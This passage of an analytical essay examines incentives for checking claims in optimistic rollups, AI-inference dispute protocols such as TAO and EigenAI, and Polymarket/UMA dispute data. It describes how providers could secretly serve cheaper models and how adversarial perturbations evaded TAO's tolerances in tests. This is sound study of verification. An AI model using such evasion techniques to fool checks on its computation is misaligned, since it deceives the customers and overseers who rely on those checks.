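*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) extends the game by letting a challenger object without checking. In its example, scaled to dollars, each side stakes $2,400, a check costs $100, and a successful fraud earns the proposer $57,600. A successful challenger receives half the proposer's stake, or $1,200, and an unsuccessful one loses $2,400.

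Landis derives rates for a mixed equilibrium, but they are not an equilibrium. The proposer cheats 30% of the time, and the checker checks 80% of claims, challenges 16% without checking and ignores 4%. When 30% of claims are false, a check earns $262.50 on average and a challenge without checking loses $1,312.50, so the checker would do better to check every claim. In an equilibrium, every option the checker uses must have the same average payoff, but the proof only makes the checker's overall average payoff zero.

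Liu and Zeng solve a similar game by comparing the options one by one. Under their formulas, with Landis's numbers, the proposer cheats on one claim in 12 and the checker checks 24 claims in 25. The checker never challenges without checking first, so one claim in 300 is false and gets through. Blind challenges would start only if a check cost more than $800, a third of the stake. The proposer would then be cheating two thirds of the time. Under Polymarket's rules, a challenger with no interest in the outcome also has to be two-thirds sure that a claim is false before challenging it.

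Landis's broader conclusion still holds. Rollup designers would like proposers to always be honest and checkers to always check, but that is not stable. If proposers were always honest, a checker would pay $100 for each check and find nothing, so it would have a reason to stop.

Blind challenges are a bigger problem where objecting is cheap and the adjudicator does the checking. A rollup challenger has to prove where the computation went wrong, so an objection without a check usually fails. Liu and Zeng contrast this with reports of cheating in a game, which officials investigate themselves. Landis also observes that a challenger with a very small stake does better to challenge at random than to pay for a check. A Texas school district would be doing much the same if it requested a rescore of every essay near a grade boundary without rereading any of them.

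### Waiting for someone else

Open systems usually have many potential challengers, and only one of them needs to act. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses why nobody may do so. Suppose an AI system calculates a service charge for ten tenants and makes an error that will cost each of them $200. One objection would correct it for everybody, but would take $20 worth of the objector's time. Each tenant would rather object than let the error stand, but would prefer that a neighbour do it.

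Let *b* be the benefit to each person, *c* the cost of objecting, *n* the number of people and *s* the chance that any one of them stays silent. Someone who objects gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who stays silent gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 people all stay silent too, which is worth *b*(1 − *s*^(*n*−1)) on average. The two are equal when *s*^(*n*−1) = *c* ÷ *b*. The chance that all *n* people stay silent is therefore

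*s*^*n* = (*c* ÷ *b*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1))

For the tenants, *c* ÷ *b* is 0.1. A tenant living alone would always object, but larger groups do worse.

| Number of people | Chance that each one objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Paying $20 to object is worthwhile for a tenant only if there is at least a 10% chance that all the others will stay silent. In equilibrium that chance is exactly 10%, however many others there are. The chance that nobody at all objects is slightly lower, because the tenant might object too, but it rises toward 10% as the group grows and each tenant becomes less likely to object.

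These tenants know that the charge is wrong. If they first had to spend $20 to check it, and the chance of an error were 20%, the check would be worth $40 to each of them. The ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chance that none of the ten checked would be 46%. If the chance of an error were below 10%, nobody would check, because the check would be worth less than $20 even to a tenant living alone.

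The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always objects and the others never do. Diekmann (1993) points out that people usually can't reach one without coordinating. Ten neighbours can agree on who reads the bill, but strangers who use the same AI system mostly have no way to make such an agreement.

Experiments support only part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the theory. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices. If each of 100 people independently acts 5% of the time, for whatever reason, the chance that nobody acts is only 0.6%.

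*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports a field experiment with more than 2,000 people on a German platform for online work. Each person received €0.90 for rating 30 forum comments, partly for hate speech. They could then volunteer to rate 30 more, and if at least one member of a team did so, everyone on it got another €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, with no significant difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300. In the largest teams, well over a hundred people therefore volunteered when one would have been enough to earn everyone the extra payment.

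About 93% of the workers could recall the size of their team, so they weren't simply ignoring it. It seems to have mattered that the ratings were useful for research on hate speech. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the extra work had no purpose beyond the bonus, team size did have a significant effect.

This is fairly good news about AI outputs that many people see and care about, such as a wrong answer about a well-known person. But no one asks the people who see an AI error to challenge it, whereas the platform asked every worker directly whether they would volunteer, and explained what the job was and roughly how long it would take.

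### Sharing one reward

A reward for finding errors gives people a reason to check, but checkers then compete for it. Mamageishvili and Felten extend their game to several validators, the participants who check claims in a rollup. Validators who catch a false claim split the deposit equally.

The chance that at least one validator checks is still *U* ÷ (*R* + *U*), or 99.9% with their numbers, because deterring the proposer requires it. With 12 validators, each therefore checks only about 44% of the time. They also expect to share the reward, so catching a false claim brings a validator about $190,000 on average, compared with $1 million for a single checker. Since a check now earns less, validators keep checking only if the proposer cheats more often, so false claims rise from about 0.9 to 3.4 per million.

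Mamageishvili and Felten print a failure probability of 3.445 × 10⁻⁶ for this example, but their formula gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, a thousandth of that. The printed figure is the chance of a false claim multiplied by the chance that somebody catches it, when it should be multiplied by the chance that nobody does. The corrected figure is still almost four times the 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ for one checker. This applies if validators who miss a false claim lose their full $100,000 stake even when somebody else catches it. If they lose nothing in that case, the failure probability is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁹.

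Both risks are tiny. But if a system has only one validator, and that validator's computer fails without the proposer knowing, every false claim gets through, which is about 0.9 per million claims. With two of 12 validators offline, about 0.01 per million get through. For this reason, Mamageishvili and Felten accept that a system may need more than one validator, though they recommend as few as possible.

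Adding a backup checker who earns money only when the regular one misses something doesn't help either. The regular checker only just breaks even, and the backup could win a reward only on the 0.1% of claims that the regular one skips. In the version with one regular checker and one backup, the backup never checks.

Liu and Zeng find that if staying silent costs a validator little compared with the reward for a successful challenge, there is an equilibrium in which one validator does all the checking and the others do none. The system then loses less than when they all check some of the time, because the active checker doesn't expect to share the reward. As with the neighbours who choose one person to read the bill, this again requires everyone to know who that person is.

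### When the proposer's allies challenge first

A dishonest proposer can also compete for the reward by challenging their own claim through another account. UMA keeps half of the loser's bond to make this expensive. Rollups face the same problem. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes a proposer who secretly controls a validator account and uses it to challenge their own false claim when an honest validator challenges it. Several disputes over one claim can run at the same time, so the proposer deliberately loses to their own account first, and that account collects the reward.

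If the system pays a share *a* of the deposit to the winner, the proposer loses only the remaining share, 1 − *a*. If the winner receives the whole deposit, which Lee says is close to how most rollups work, the proposer loses almost nothing when a fraud fails. The system still rejects the false claim, but the honest validator has paid for the check and earns nothing.

A proposer without an ally could auction the right to win the dispute first. Honest validators would bid nearly the full reward, since those who don't win get nothing, and the proposer would keep the winning payment. In Lee's model, bidders value the reward slightly differently, within a range *μ*, and with *n* bidders the proposer's expected loss is

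(1 − *a*) × deposit + 2*μ* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Suppose the winner receives the whole deposit and *μ* is $6,000. The proposer then loses $4,000 with two bidders but only $1,000 with 11, so more competition among challengers makes fraud cheaper. With 11 bidders, the winner gains about $500 on average, before the cost of taking part. Lee treats bidding as worthwhile if this gain covers a bidder's costs, but bidders don't know in advance who will win. The average gain across all 11 is only about $45, so fewer validators would join than Lee's condition implies.

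Lee suggests holding the reward until every dispute over the claim has ended, so that an attacker gains nothing by losing to an ally first. Attackers might still spot a challenge before the blockchain records it and file their own alongside it. Validators could also submit sealed challenges and reveal them later, which would prevent an ally from copying them but require extra transactions.

Arbitrum avoids the problem mainly by paying challengers very little. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, people who put up money to defend the correct claim get their bonds back and share 1% of what the attacker forfeits. The rest goes to the treasury of Arbitrum's governing organisation, which may decide to pay them more. The stated reason for the low reward is that an attacker could otherwise profit by also posting the honest side's bonds. One per cent of the 3,600 ETH bond behind a false claim is 36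 ETH, or $72,000 at $2,000 per ETH. That is still a lot compared with the cost of a check, but only people who put up money for the dispute receive it.

### Paying one winner or several

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any reward can ensure both that every honest challenger at least breaks even on average and that the proposer and any allies lose at least a set share of the deposit. Their answer depends on whether the system pays only the first successful challenger or all of them.

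If only the first challenger gets paid, whoever controls the order of challenges can sell the first place. If the proposer sells it, an ally of the proposer can outbid everyone, because the payment stays between them and they lose nothing overall. Honest challengers then never win, and they lose what they spent finding the error, however large the reward. If an outsider sells it, competition raises the price until the winner has almost nothing left to cover the cost of checking.

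A fair lottery works better, but the reward has to grow with the number of challengers. Each of *N* challengers pays to find the error and has a 1 in *N* chance of being first, so the reward must be at least

*N* × cost of finding the error + cost of completing one dispute

If these costs are $100 and $500, ten challengers need a reward of $1,500 and 1,000 challengers need $100,500.

The same effect appears on Polymarket, where only the first person to dispute an answer can win the reward. If ten people each spend $4 checking every answer and are equally likely to be first, they break even only if 10.7% of answers are wrong, compared with about 1.1% for a single checker. So when few answers are wrong, at most a few checkers can break even, and the others have good reason to leave.

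If the system splits the reward equally among all successful challengers, an ally can no longer take the whole reward by being first. The proposer's group recovers only its own share, and honest challengers have no reason to pay for priority. Lee and colleagues show that a suitable reward can then meet both goals. But every challenger must now find the error and complete a dispute, so the reward must be at least *N* times the full cost of doing both. At the same costs as before, the minimum is $6,000 for ten challengers and $600,000 for 1,000, far more than in the fair lottery.

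Lee and colleagues describe their result as scale-free under certain conditions, meaning that the deposit doesn't have to grow with the number of honest challengers. This is true only within a limited range. Suppose 40 challengers are the proposer's allies, a full challenge costs $600, and the proposer and those allies must together lose at least 80% of the deposit. The required deposit is then $120,000 for any total from 81 to 200 challengers, which is already enough to cover 200 challenges at $600 each. Beyond 200, it rises by $600 for each additional challenger, because the reward comes out of the deposit, which therefore can't be less than the cost of a challenge times the total number of challengers.

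The result also assumes that the proposer's allies make up fewer than half of the challengers. A proposer might exceed that limit where anyone can open many accounts, although each account would have to post a bond and complete its own dispute. Ensuring that every honest challenger breaks even is also a demanding goal, given that one is enough to stop a false claim. Lee and colleagues defend the goal because a system that aims to pay only one challenger depends on who happens to take part and how much they must pay for priority.

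### People who check anyway

These models leave out people who check for reasons other than a reward. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real rollups to be safer than they calculated, because some validators are altruistic or care about their reputation. Landis adds that frequent users and traders may run a validator to get the data it provides or to protect their own transactions.

Arbitrum relies on people with money on it to defend it, since they could lose that money if a false claim got through. Someone with $1 million at stake has reason to spend $1 on a check if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that the claim is false and nobody else will catch it. Arbitrum's documentation acknowledges the verifier's dilemma but describes no routine payment for checking, although it mentions tests that reward validators for paying attention as a possible later addition. The Arbitrum Foundation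 also runs a validator that posts claims, using money from the organisation that governs Arbitrum.

Checking a rollup is also unusually easy. Every Arbitrum node checks claims by default, so people who run one for other reasons check with almost no extra work. However, their nodes only raise an alarm, and somebody still has to put up the money for a challenge. Most AI outputs are harder to check. Reading an AI-written summary of a contract doesn't verify the summary, and the reader may have to go through the whole contract to find a mistake.

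Altruists also help much more when everyone sees the same output. If one person in 100 checks carefully regardless of reward, and 300 people independently see the same claim, there is a 95% chance at least one of them checks it. But if an AI system sends each of 300 people a separate decision, only about three of those decisions get a careful check. So the blockchain designer's hope that one honest checker is enough doesn't apply to insurance denials, exam marks or rejected job applications, where often only the person affected sees the decision.

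## Can a challenge settle whether an AI's answer was wrong?

Someone who finds a mistake in an AI output still has to convince the adjudicator, and whether they can depends on what the challenge process can test. Suppose a hospital pays a cloud provider to summarise a patient's records with a particular AI model. A challenger might allege that the provider secretly ran a cheaper model, or that the summary is false. Engineers have found fairly good ways to settle whether the provider ran the right model. It is much harder to settle whether the summary is true, and most challenge protocols for AI don't attempt it.

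### The right model and the right answer

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) calls these two tasks computational and semantic verification. Computational verification, the only kind Koomullil attempts, shows that an output meets a stated specification, given certain inputs. Semantic verification would show that a diagnosis or a legal argument is correct, and doing so requires a formal description of the world.

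An output can pass either test and fail the other. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) discusses a scheme in which small AI models score the quality of each answer but nobody checks where the answer came from. A provider could overcharge customers by billing them for a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and serving answers from one with 8 billion, as long as those answers still scored well.

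### How TAO narrows a dispute

A challenger can rerun a model to check whether the provider ran the right one, but a mismatch alone doesn't prove that it didn't, because honest runs on different machines rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, a common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice still gives 16,777,216. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. AI models do billions of such sums, and the chips that run them (GPUs) don't all do them in the same order.

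*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that allows for these differences. Before anyone uses a model, its owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its parameters and of the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. The owner also publishes a tolerance for each operation. To set the tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, took the largest differences they saw between machines, and tripled them.

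The provider then runs the model, puts up a deposit and posts a fingerprint that commits it to the input and output. If nobody objects within the challenge window, the provider receives payment. A challenger has to run the same model on the same input and can open a dispute if the results differ by more than the tolerance.

The two sides then search for the first operation where their results differ. Rollups such as Arbitrum settle disputes by a similar search, and *Game of Coding* (2026) explains the method in general terms. Suppose a model has 4,000 operations. The provider commits to its intermediate results at the halfway point. If the challenger's results match there, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Twelve halvings narrow the search to a single operation. Yao and colleagues tested models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations, and disputes took 11 to 13 rounds.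 Splitting the sequence into twelve parts each time cut this to about three rounds for one of the models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes other protocols for disputes about AI computations, including opML and Verde, which also break the work into smaller units.

By the end of the search, both sides agree on the inputs to one operation and disagree only about its output. The challenger can ask for a check of whether the provider's output is within the largest error rounding could produce, and this check requires no vote. This loose limit is 100 to 1,000 times the differences Yao and colleagues measured in language models. If the output is within it, a committee re-runs the operation and votes on whether the output is also within the published tolerance. The committee needs an honest majority, but it repeats only one operation out of thousands.

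Yao and colleagues tested the protocol by playing a dishonest provider who knows all the tolerances and slightly changes the intermediate numbers to alter the model's final choice of word or label. None of these attacks succeeded when the tolerances were set at three times the measured differences. When only the looser rounding limit applied, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B, which is why TAO needs the committee. The protocol raised no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

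A challenger must be able to run the model, so TAO suits models with public parameters, or regulated settings where the owner lets approved checkers run a private model. Customers of a closed model generally can't produce the evidence a dispute requires.

### Who pays for checking under TAO

TAO combines voluntary challenges with random audits. Volunteers pay for their own checks, put up a deposit, and receive a share of the provider's forfeited deposit if they win. In an audit, a committee checks a randomly chosen output. The committee's pay comes from users' fees if the output passes and from the provider's deposit if it fails.

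Let *S* be the amount a cheating provider loses, *p* the chance of detection from both sources together, and *f* the chance that an honest provider loses a dispute by mistake. Honesty is the better choice for the provider if

*S* > saving from cheating ÷ (*p* − *f*)

Suppose an honest run costs $1, a cheaper model costs $0.20, and the chance of detection is 5%. A penalty above $16 is then enough to make switching to the cheaper model unprofitable on average, assuming no mistaken penalties.

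Yao and colleagues also require that the reward for a successful challenge exceed its cost, but this requirement leaves out the cost of re-runs that find nothing wrong. Suppose the penalty is $20 and the challenger receives half. A re-run costs $1, and a dispute costs about the same, because disputes in the tests took the challenger between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of a normal run. Leaving aside blockchain fees, a successful challenge earns $9 after dispute costs. Since the challenger spends $1 on every output it checks, checking breaks even only if the provider cheats on more than 11% of outputs.

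A provider who cheats less often than that would attract no profit-seeking volunteers, so the audits alone would have to provide the 5% chance of detection. The model doesn't capture this problem because it treats the rate of voluntary challenges as given. A larger penalty would help. With a $1,000 penalty and the same half share, checking breaks even when about 0.2% of outputs are fraudulent.

### EigenAI and exact re-runs

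EigenAI, a service that runs open AI models, makes every honest run identical, so checkers don't need to allow for small differences. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, fix the type of GPU, the software versions, the order of additions and the random seed used to choose words. They ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with the same type of GPU, and all 10,000 runs matched to the last bit. This added about 1.8% to the delay. Runs on two different types of GPU never matched, so anyone checking an output needs the same type of GPU as the operator.

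The operator posts an encrypted copy of the request and output, with a signed receipt. During the challenge window, anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers for a "light audit", which carries no penalty. A full challenge goes to a larger committee, whose members re-run the request inside secure hardware and compare the results byte for byte. The output stands if at least two thirds of the votes confirm it. Otherwise the operator loses its stake and the majority's output replaces the disputed one. This rule favours challengers, since a challenge succeeds with just over a third of the votes.

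When a challenge succeeds, the challenger and the verifiers each receive a share of the operator's stake, set by the system's governing body. User fees may fund small bounties for light audits. Alves and colleagues don't specify who pays for a full re-run that confirms the output, or whether the challenger must post a bond. If a failed challenge cost nothing, users could demand a re-run of every answer they disliked.

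The encryption also limits who is likely to challenge. Outsiders can check receipts but can't read the prompts or answers, so they can't spot suspicious outputs. The user who sent the request can. EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* says that anyone with suitable GPUs will be able to repeat a request, but most users probably don't own a GPU that can run a model with 120 billion parameters.

### A false answer that passes both checks

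Alves and colleagues suggest using EigenAI to decide prediction markets. Suppose an operator uses gpt-oss-120b, one of the models EigenCloud lists for the service, to determine from a set of news reports who won a baseball game. The model misreads a report and names the losing team. A trader who stands to lose $5,000 files a full challenge and attaches the official score.

The committee re-runs the request, gets the same wrong team byte for byte, and confirms the output. The official score doesn't matter because the committee decides only whether this model gives this answer to this prompt. Under TAO, the trader could not find an operation to dispute, since an honest re-run would match the provider's at every step. The trader has no chance of winning in either system, so no reward would make the challenge worthwhile.

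Both protocols work as designed here. Alves and colleagues define correctness as the result of running the declared model on the declared request. *AEX* (2026), which describes a way to sign AI services' responses, lists factual correctness among the things it does not prove. The same limit applies to training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses random audits to check whether a provider trained a model as instructed, but a model trained faithfully on false data would pass.

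### Comparing meanings instead of bytes

Some AI systems word their answer differently each time, so a challenger can't compare bytes or intermediate results. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tests a challenge that compares meanings. The challenger re-runs the request several times, and software measures the distance between the original answer and each new one, with similar texts scoring close to zero. The original answer passes if the median distance is at most 0.608, a threshold Alimoğlu chose using earlier answers.

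The test accepted all 15 honest answers and rejected all 14 that came from unrelated questions. But when Alimoğlu submitted confident false answers to the right question, 27 of 29 passed with five re-runs. One that passed reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles. Its distance score was only 0.115 because it was about the same subject as the true answer. More re-runs didn't help because they only measured the same small distance more precisely.

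A stricter rule, which sets the threshold by how much the re-runs differ from one another, caught 19 of the 29 false answers. With five re-runs it rejected no honest answers, but with three re-runs it rejected 3 of the 15. Two challengers can also reach different verdicts on the same answer, and the protocol has no way to choose between the verdicts.

Alimoğlu's protocol has no bonds, but these rates can be applied to Polymarket's terms, under which a challenger risks $750 to win $375. Under the fixed threshold, someone who challenged each of the 29 false answers would be right every time but still lose about $672 per challenge on average. Under the stricter rule, they would lose about $13 per challenge, because they would win 66% of the time, just short of the two thirds needed to break even.

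Even a perfect comparison would test only whether the model gives the same answer again. If the model usually reversed the two battles, the false account would pass, and an operator who corrected it might be penalised.

### What it takes to prove an answer false

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a protocol for disputes about the content of an answer. A solver, which can be an AI agent or a person, posts a bond and submits a result with supporting evidence. Anyone can challenge the result, and one or more verifiers then rule on the dispute. The verifiers post bonds too, and anyone can challenge their ruling. The process ends when nobody challenges a result or ruling during its challenge window.

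The protocol depends on the condition

*B* > *F* ÷ *P*

where *B* is the bond at risk, *F* is the cost of showing that the result is wrong, and *P* is the estimated chance that it contains an error. If showing an error costs $20 and 2% of results are wrong, the bond must exceed $1,000. Shi and Joo also assume that whenever a result is wrong, at least one participant can detect and demonstrate the error at finite cost. They limit the protocol to "tractably falsifiable tasks", where this is practical.

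Shi and Joo expect the protocol to become stronger as AI improves, because checking will become cheaper and detection more reliable. But better AI also makes fewer errors, which lowers *P*. If the cost of showing an error fell from $20 to $2 while the error rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, the required bond would double to $2,000. For tasks that attract little attention, they suggest paying challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit.

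The condition also assumes that a challenger who demonstrates an error wins. If verifiers uphold only a share *q* of correct challenges, the bond must exceed *F* ÷ (*P* × *q*), even if the challenger posts no bond. How large a bond this requires depends on the kind of output.

A mathematical proof written for a proof checker such as Lean meets the condition easily, because anyone can run the checker and everyone gets the same result. Koomullil's collection of 22 types of formal certificate takes about ten seconds to check on an ordinary computer. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder, so the challenger must also look for unproved assumptions. Koomullil's procedure lists every assumption for this reason. If a check costs 10 cents and 2% of proofs are faulty, a bond of just over $5 is enough to make checking worthwhile. People could still disagree about whether the formal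 statement matches the intended theorem.

A medical summary meets the condition only in part. Koomullil gives the example of a system that says a patient's kidney function is within the approved range for a drug, although the drug label it retrieved contradicts this. A challenger can put the two passages side by side. Software can also help. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Koomullil's method caught every contradiction he had inserted, with a false alarm rate of 6.4%. But the method relies on an AI model to judge whether a passage contradicts a claim, and it can't catch an error that the retrieved documents share.

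Omissions are harder to prove. If the summary leaves out a mild drug reaction from ten years ago, doctors may disagree about whether that is an error or good editing. Suppose a challenge takes $100 of a clinician's time, 2% of summaries have such an omission, and verifiers uphold 60% of justified challenges. The bond would have to exceed $8,333, compared with $5,000 if verifiers upheld all justified challenges.

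Sometimes the only person who knows about an error cannot prove it. A patient may be certain that an AI summary misreports what she told her doctor, but nobody else heard the conversation. Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenAI, describes a similar kind of fault in the whitepaper for its EIGEN token. If several computers each hold part of a secret and the secret leaks, its owner may know that the computers' operators colluded, but an outsider can't rule out that the owner leaked it. Eigen Labs concludes that a system cannot punish such faults and can only try to make them less likely.

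A challenge can't show that a value judgement was wrong unless people first agree on a standard. If an AI system decides which of two applicants deserves a grant, the losing applicant can't prove the choice was an error without such a standard, however much they spend. Shi and Joo suggest that each deployment publish shared standards for ambiguous cases, such as whether the spirit of an instruction outweighs its letter. If the published rules award five points for published research and the system gave three, the applicant can prove the error. But an applicant who thinks the rules undervalue teaching still has no error to challenge.

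### How vagueness reduces challenges

Most questions fall somewhere between a formal proof and a value judgement in how clearly they can be answered. Eigen Labs proposes its token for questions on which any two reasonable observers would agree, such as whether a reported price of $1 for a bitcoin is wrong. As a question becomes vaguer, adjudicators disagree more often, and a correct challenge becomes less likely to win. Under Polymarket's terms, people with no stake in the outcome are the first to lose their incentive to challenge, once the chance of winning falls below two thirds. At a 50% chance, challenging a known error is worthwhile only for someone with more than $375 at stake, and at 30% only for someone with more than $1,375 at stake.

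Vagueness also makes mistaken challenges more attractive. Suppose a question is clear enough that adjudicators uphold 90% of correct challenges and 10% of mistaken ones. Anyone who knows of an error then gains on average by challenging it, even with no money at stake, while a trader who lost fairly gains on average only with more than $6,375 at stake. If the question is so vague that the rates are 55% and 45%, a correct challenge pays off on average only with more than about $239 at stake, and a mistaken one with more than about $542. A trader with $600 at stake would then challenge whether the answer was right or wrong, and someone with no stake would not challenge even if they were certain it was wrong.

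## Who disputes answers in prediction-market oracles?

UMA's contracts log every proposal and dispute about a Polymarket question on a public blockchain, so researchers can count the disputes and compare the addresses that filed them. The logs don't show whether a person or a bot chose an answer, but the rules for challengers are the same either way.

### From the first dispute to the vote

In late 2026 Polymarket had a market on activity in the bitcoin wallets that Arkham, a blockchain data company, attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. Challengers disputed two "Yes" proposals in a row. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*, these disputes sent the market to final review by UMA's token holders. A single objection can't force a vote on a market's result, because the first dispute only leads to a new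 proposal.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs this process for 185,550 Polymarket questions up to the end of November 2025. After a first dispute, someone usually proposes a new answer quickly, with a median wait of between 5 and 48 minutes depending on which Polymarket contract handled the question. Most of these new answers stand, but 253 of 1,477 (about 17%) drew another dispute, compared with under 1% of first answers. Disputes therefore cluster in a small number of questions on which people really disagree.

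After a second dispute, the median time to settlement was roughly three to four days. Tying up $750 for four days costs a challenger about 40 cents at 5% interest, so the delay matters much less than the risk of losing the bond.

### How often people dispute

Nechepurenko counts 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, a rate of about 1%. The rate varied a great deal between contracts.

| Polymarket contract | Proposals | Disputes | Dispute rate |
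|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest contract | 3,006 | 22 | 0.7% |
| V2 | 27,831 | 711 | 2.6% |
| V3.1 | 12,916 | 102 | 0.8% |
| NegRisk | 60,546 | 625 | 1.0% |
| V4 | 55,132 | 144 | 0.26% |

NegRisk handles linked questions, such as which of several candidates will win an election. V4 is the only contract in the table that uses the newer version of UMA's oracle, in which Polymarket can restrict who proposes answers.

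The overall dispute rate has since fallen further. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,123,464 proposals and 4,334 disputes up to 1 September 2026, or about 0.2%. If the two datasets cover the same contracts, the last nine months of that period added nearly two million proposals and 2,730 disputes, a rate of 0.14%.

The number of disputes rose over the same months. Barron's (2026) counted 354 UMA votes tied to Polymarket in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. By mid-May, people had disputed more than 1,150 markets that year, which Chepkova notes already exceeded the total for 2025. The number of answers has grown much faster than the number of disputes.

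A low dispute rate does not show that answers are accurate. Nechepurenko reports that between September and November 2025, the first proposal on V4 matched the final result in 99.8% to 99.9% of settled cases, but warns against reading these figures as accuracy. When nobody disputes a proposal, it becomes the final result, so the two match automatically. In November they differed in about 28 of 27,102 cases. If 2% of that month's first proposals, or about 542, had been wrong and challengers had corrected only 28 of them, agreement would still have been 99.9%. If nobody had disputed anything, it would have been 100%.

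UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) says that "incorrect proposals don't cause resolution errors", which is a stronger claim than the data support. It holds for incorrect proposals that somebody disputes and the voters reject. Finding out how many others there are would require rechecking markets that nobody disputed.

### Answers that come too soon

Most disputes seem to concern timing. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA voting records from before June 2026 and sorted them by the voters' decision.

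| Decision | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 54% |
| Yes | 823 | 25% |
| No | 640 | 19% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2% |

A decision of "too early" means the market's rules did not yet allow an answer, even if the proposed answer later turned out to be right. For example, someone might propose "No" on Wednesday in a market on whether a law will pass by Friday. Liu and colleagues treat these proposals as harmless timing mistakes, since a premature answer is not in itself a sign of manipulation.

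The records contain far more votes than the 253 second-round disputes Nechepurenko found, even allowing for the extra six months, so they probably include votes on first disputes. Those votes would decide who keeps the bonds while the market moves to a new round.

A premature answer is about the easiest error to challenge, because the challenger can check a date in the rules against the calendar without judging what happened. The voters' decision is also fairly predictable. If challengers won every dispute that ended in "too early", they would need to win only 28% of the others to reach the two-thirds overall success rate at which a stranger breaks even. The voting records don't show how many of the others they won, because they include the final answer but not the answer that was challenged.

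The fact that most disputes are about timing probably reflects challengers' choices as much as proposers' errors. An answer proposed after the deadline that misreads a complicated rule takes longer to check and is harder to dispute successfully, so it is less likely to appear in these records even if such errors are common.

### Who files the disputes

In November 2025, 39 addresses filed 64 disputes about V4 questions. The busiest address filed eight, and the busiest five filed 20 between them. The other 34 averaged 1.3 each. Proposing was much more concentrated. Of the 89 addresses that proposed answers that month, the busiest made 45% of the proposals and the busiest five made 71%.

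We would expect this pattern if most challengers were ordinary traders who object now and then when a wrong answer would cost them money. But one professional could file disputes from ten addresses, and several people could use the same address through a shared service. An address also doesn't show whether its owner has a bet on the market through another account, or why they objected. Nechepurenko does not try to identify the owners, so the 39 addresses could belong to 39 people or to five.

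Traders with large positions have by far the strongest incentive to dispute answers. In a 2026 market on bitcoin sales, one trader had bet $19,610 on "Yes" at about 11 cents a token and stood to receive about $200,000. With a $750 bond, a dispute would be worthwhile for that trader even if it had only a 0.4% chance of success. When the stakes are this large, someone will almost certainly object to an unfavourable answer, whether or not it is wrong.

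Others dispute answers to collect part of the proposer's bond. UMA describes people who encourage newcomers to propose incorrect answers and then dispute them for profit. These challengers don't have to search for errors, because they know in advance where the error will be. The newcomer loses $750, and the challenger gains $375 if nobody else disputes first. Such a dispute appears in the statistics as a successful correction, although the error might not have occurred without the challenger. The number of successful disputes therefore overstates how many errors bounty seekers find.

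Rival proposers may also have a motive to dispute, because a dispute reopens the question and someone who proposes the right answer in the next round may collect a reward. The number of disputes that come from rivals is unknown, since the same address can propose answers, dispute them and trade, and its owner can also use a different address for each role.

Evidence on profits is thin and mostly concerns trading. DL News examined the wallets of prominent members of Poly Alpha, a chat group for Polymarket traders. They had won thousands of dollars in markets with disputed results and rarely lost money in them. One member was among the ten biggest winners in seven such markets. He denied any wrongdoing and said the group only discussed trading and its members often disagreed about outcomes. His profits could come from reading the rules more carefully than other people, predicting how UMA's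 voters would rule, or influencing those voters. The wallet records alone don't show which.

A challenger can also profit from trading after the dispute begins. Jia and colleagues found that 2,347 of 2,358 disputed markets had trades within 24 hours of the dispute. The median time to the first trade was an hour, and trading peaked around the seventh hour. Someone who expects to win a dispute can therefore buy more of the tokens that would pay out if they win. This makes challenges more rewarding than the $375 alone, at least in markets with enough people willing to take the other side.

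Disputed markets are probably much larger than average. Briefs (2026), a newsletter summarising a Bloomberg analysis, reports that the 230 contracts disputed in April 2026 had more than $1 billion in trading volume, an average of over $4 million. Jia and colleagues find trades in about 2.4 million markets. Even if trading in these markets totalled $500 billion, ten times the figure they give for prediction markets, the average would be only about $200,000.

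This fits the idea that people object when they have more to lose. However, large markets also attract more attention and often concern political questions with vague wording, and a few enormous markets raise the average. A proper test would compare dispute rates for small and large markets of the same kind, such as baseball games. Nechepurenko does not measure the markets' value.

### Why approved proposers face fewer disputes

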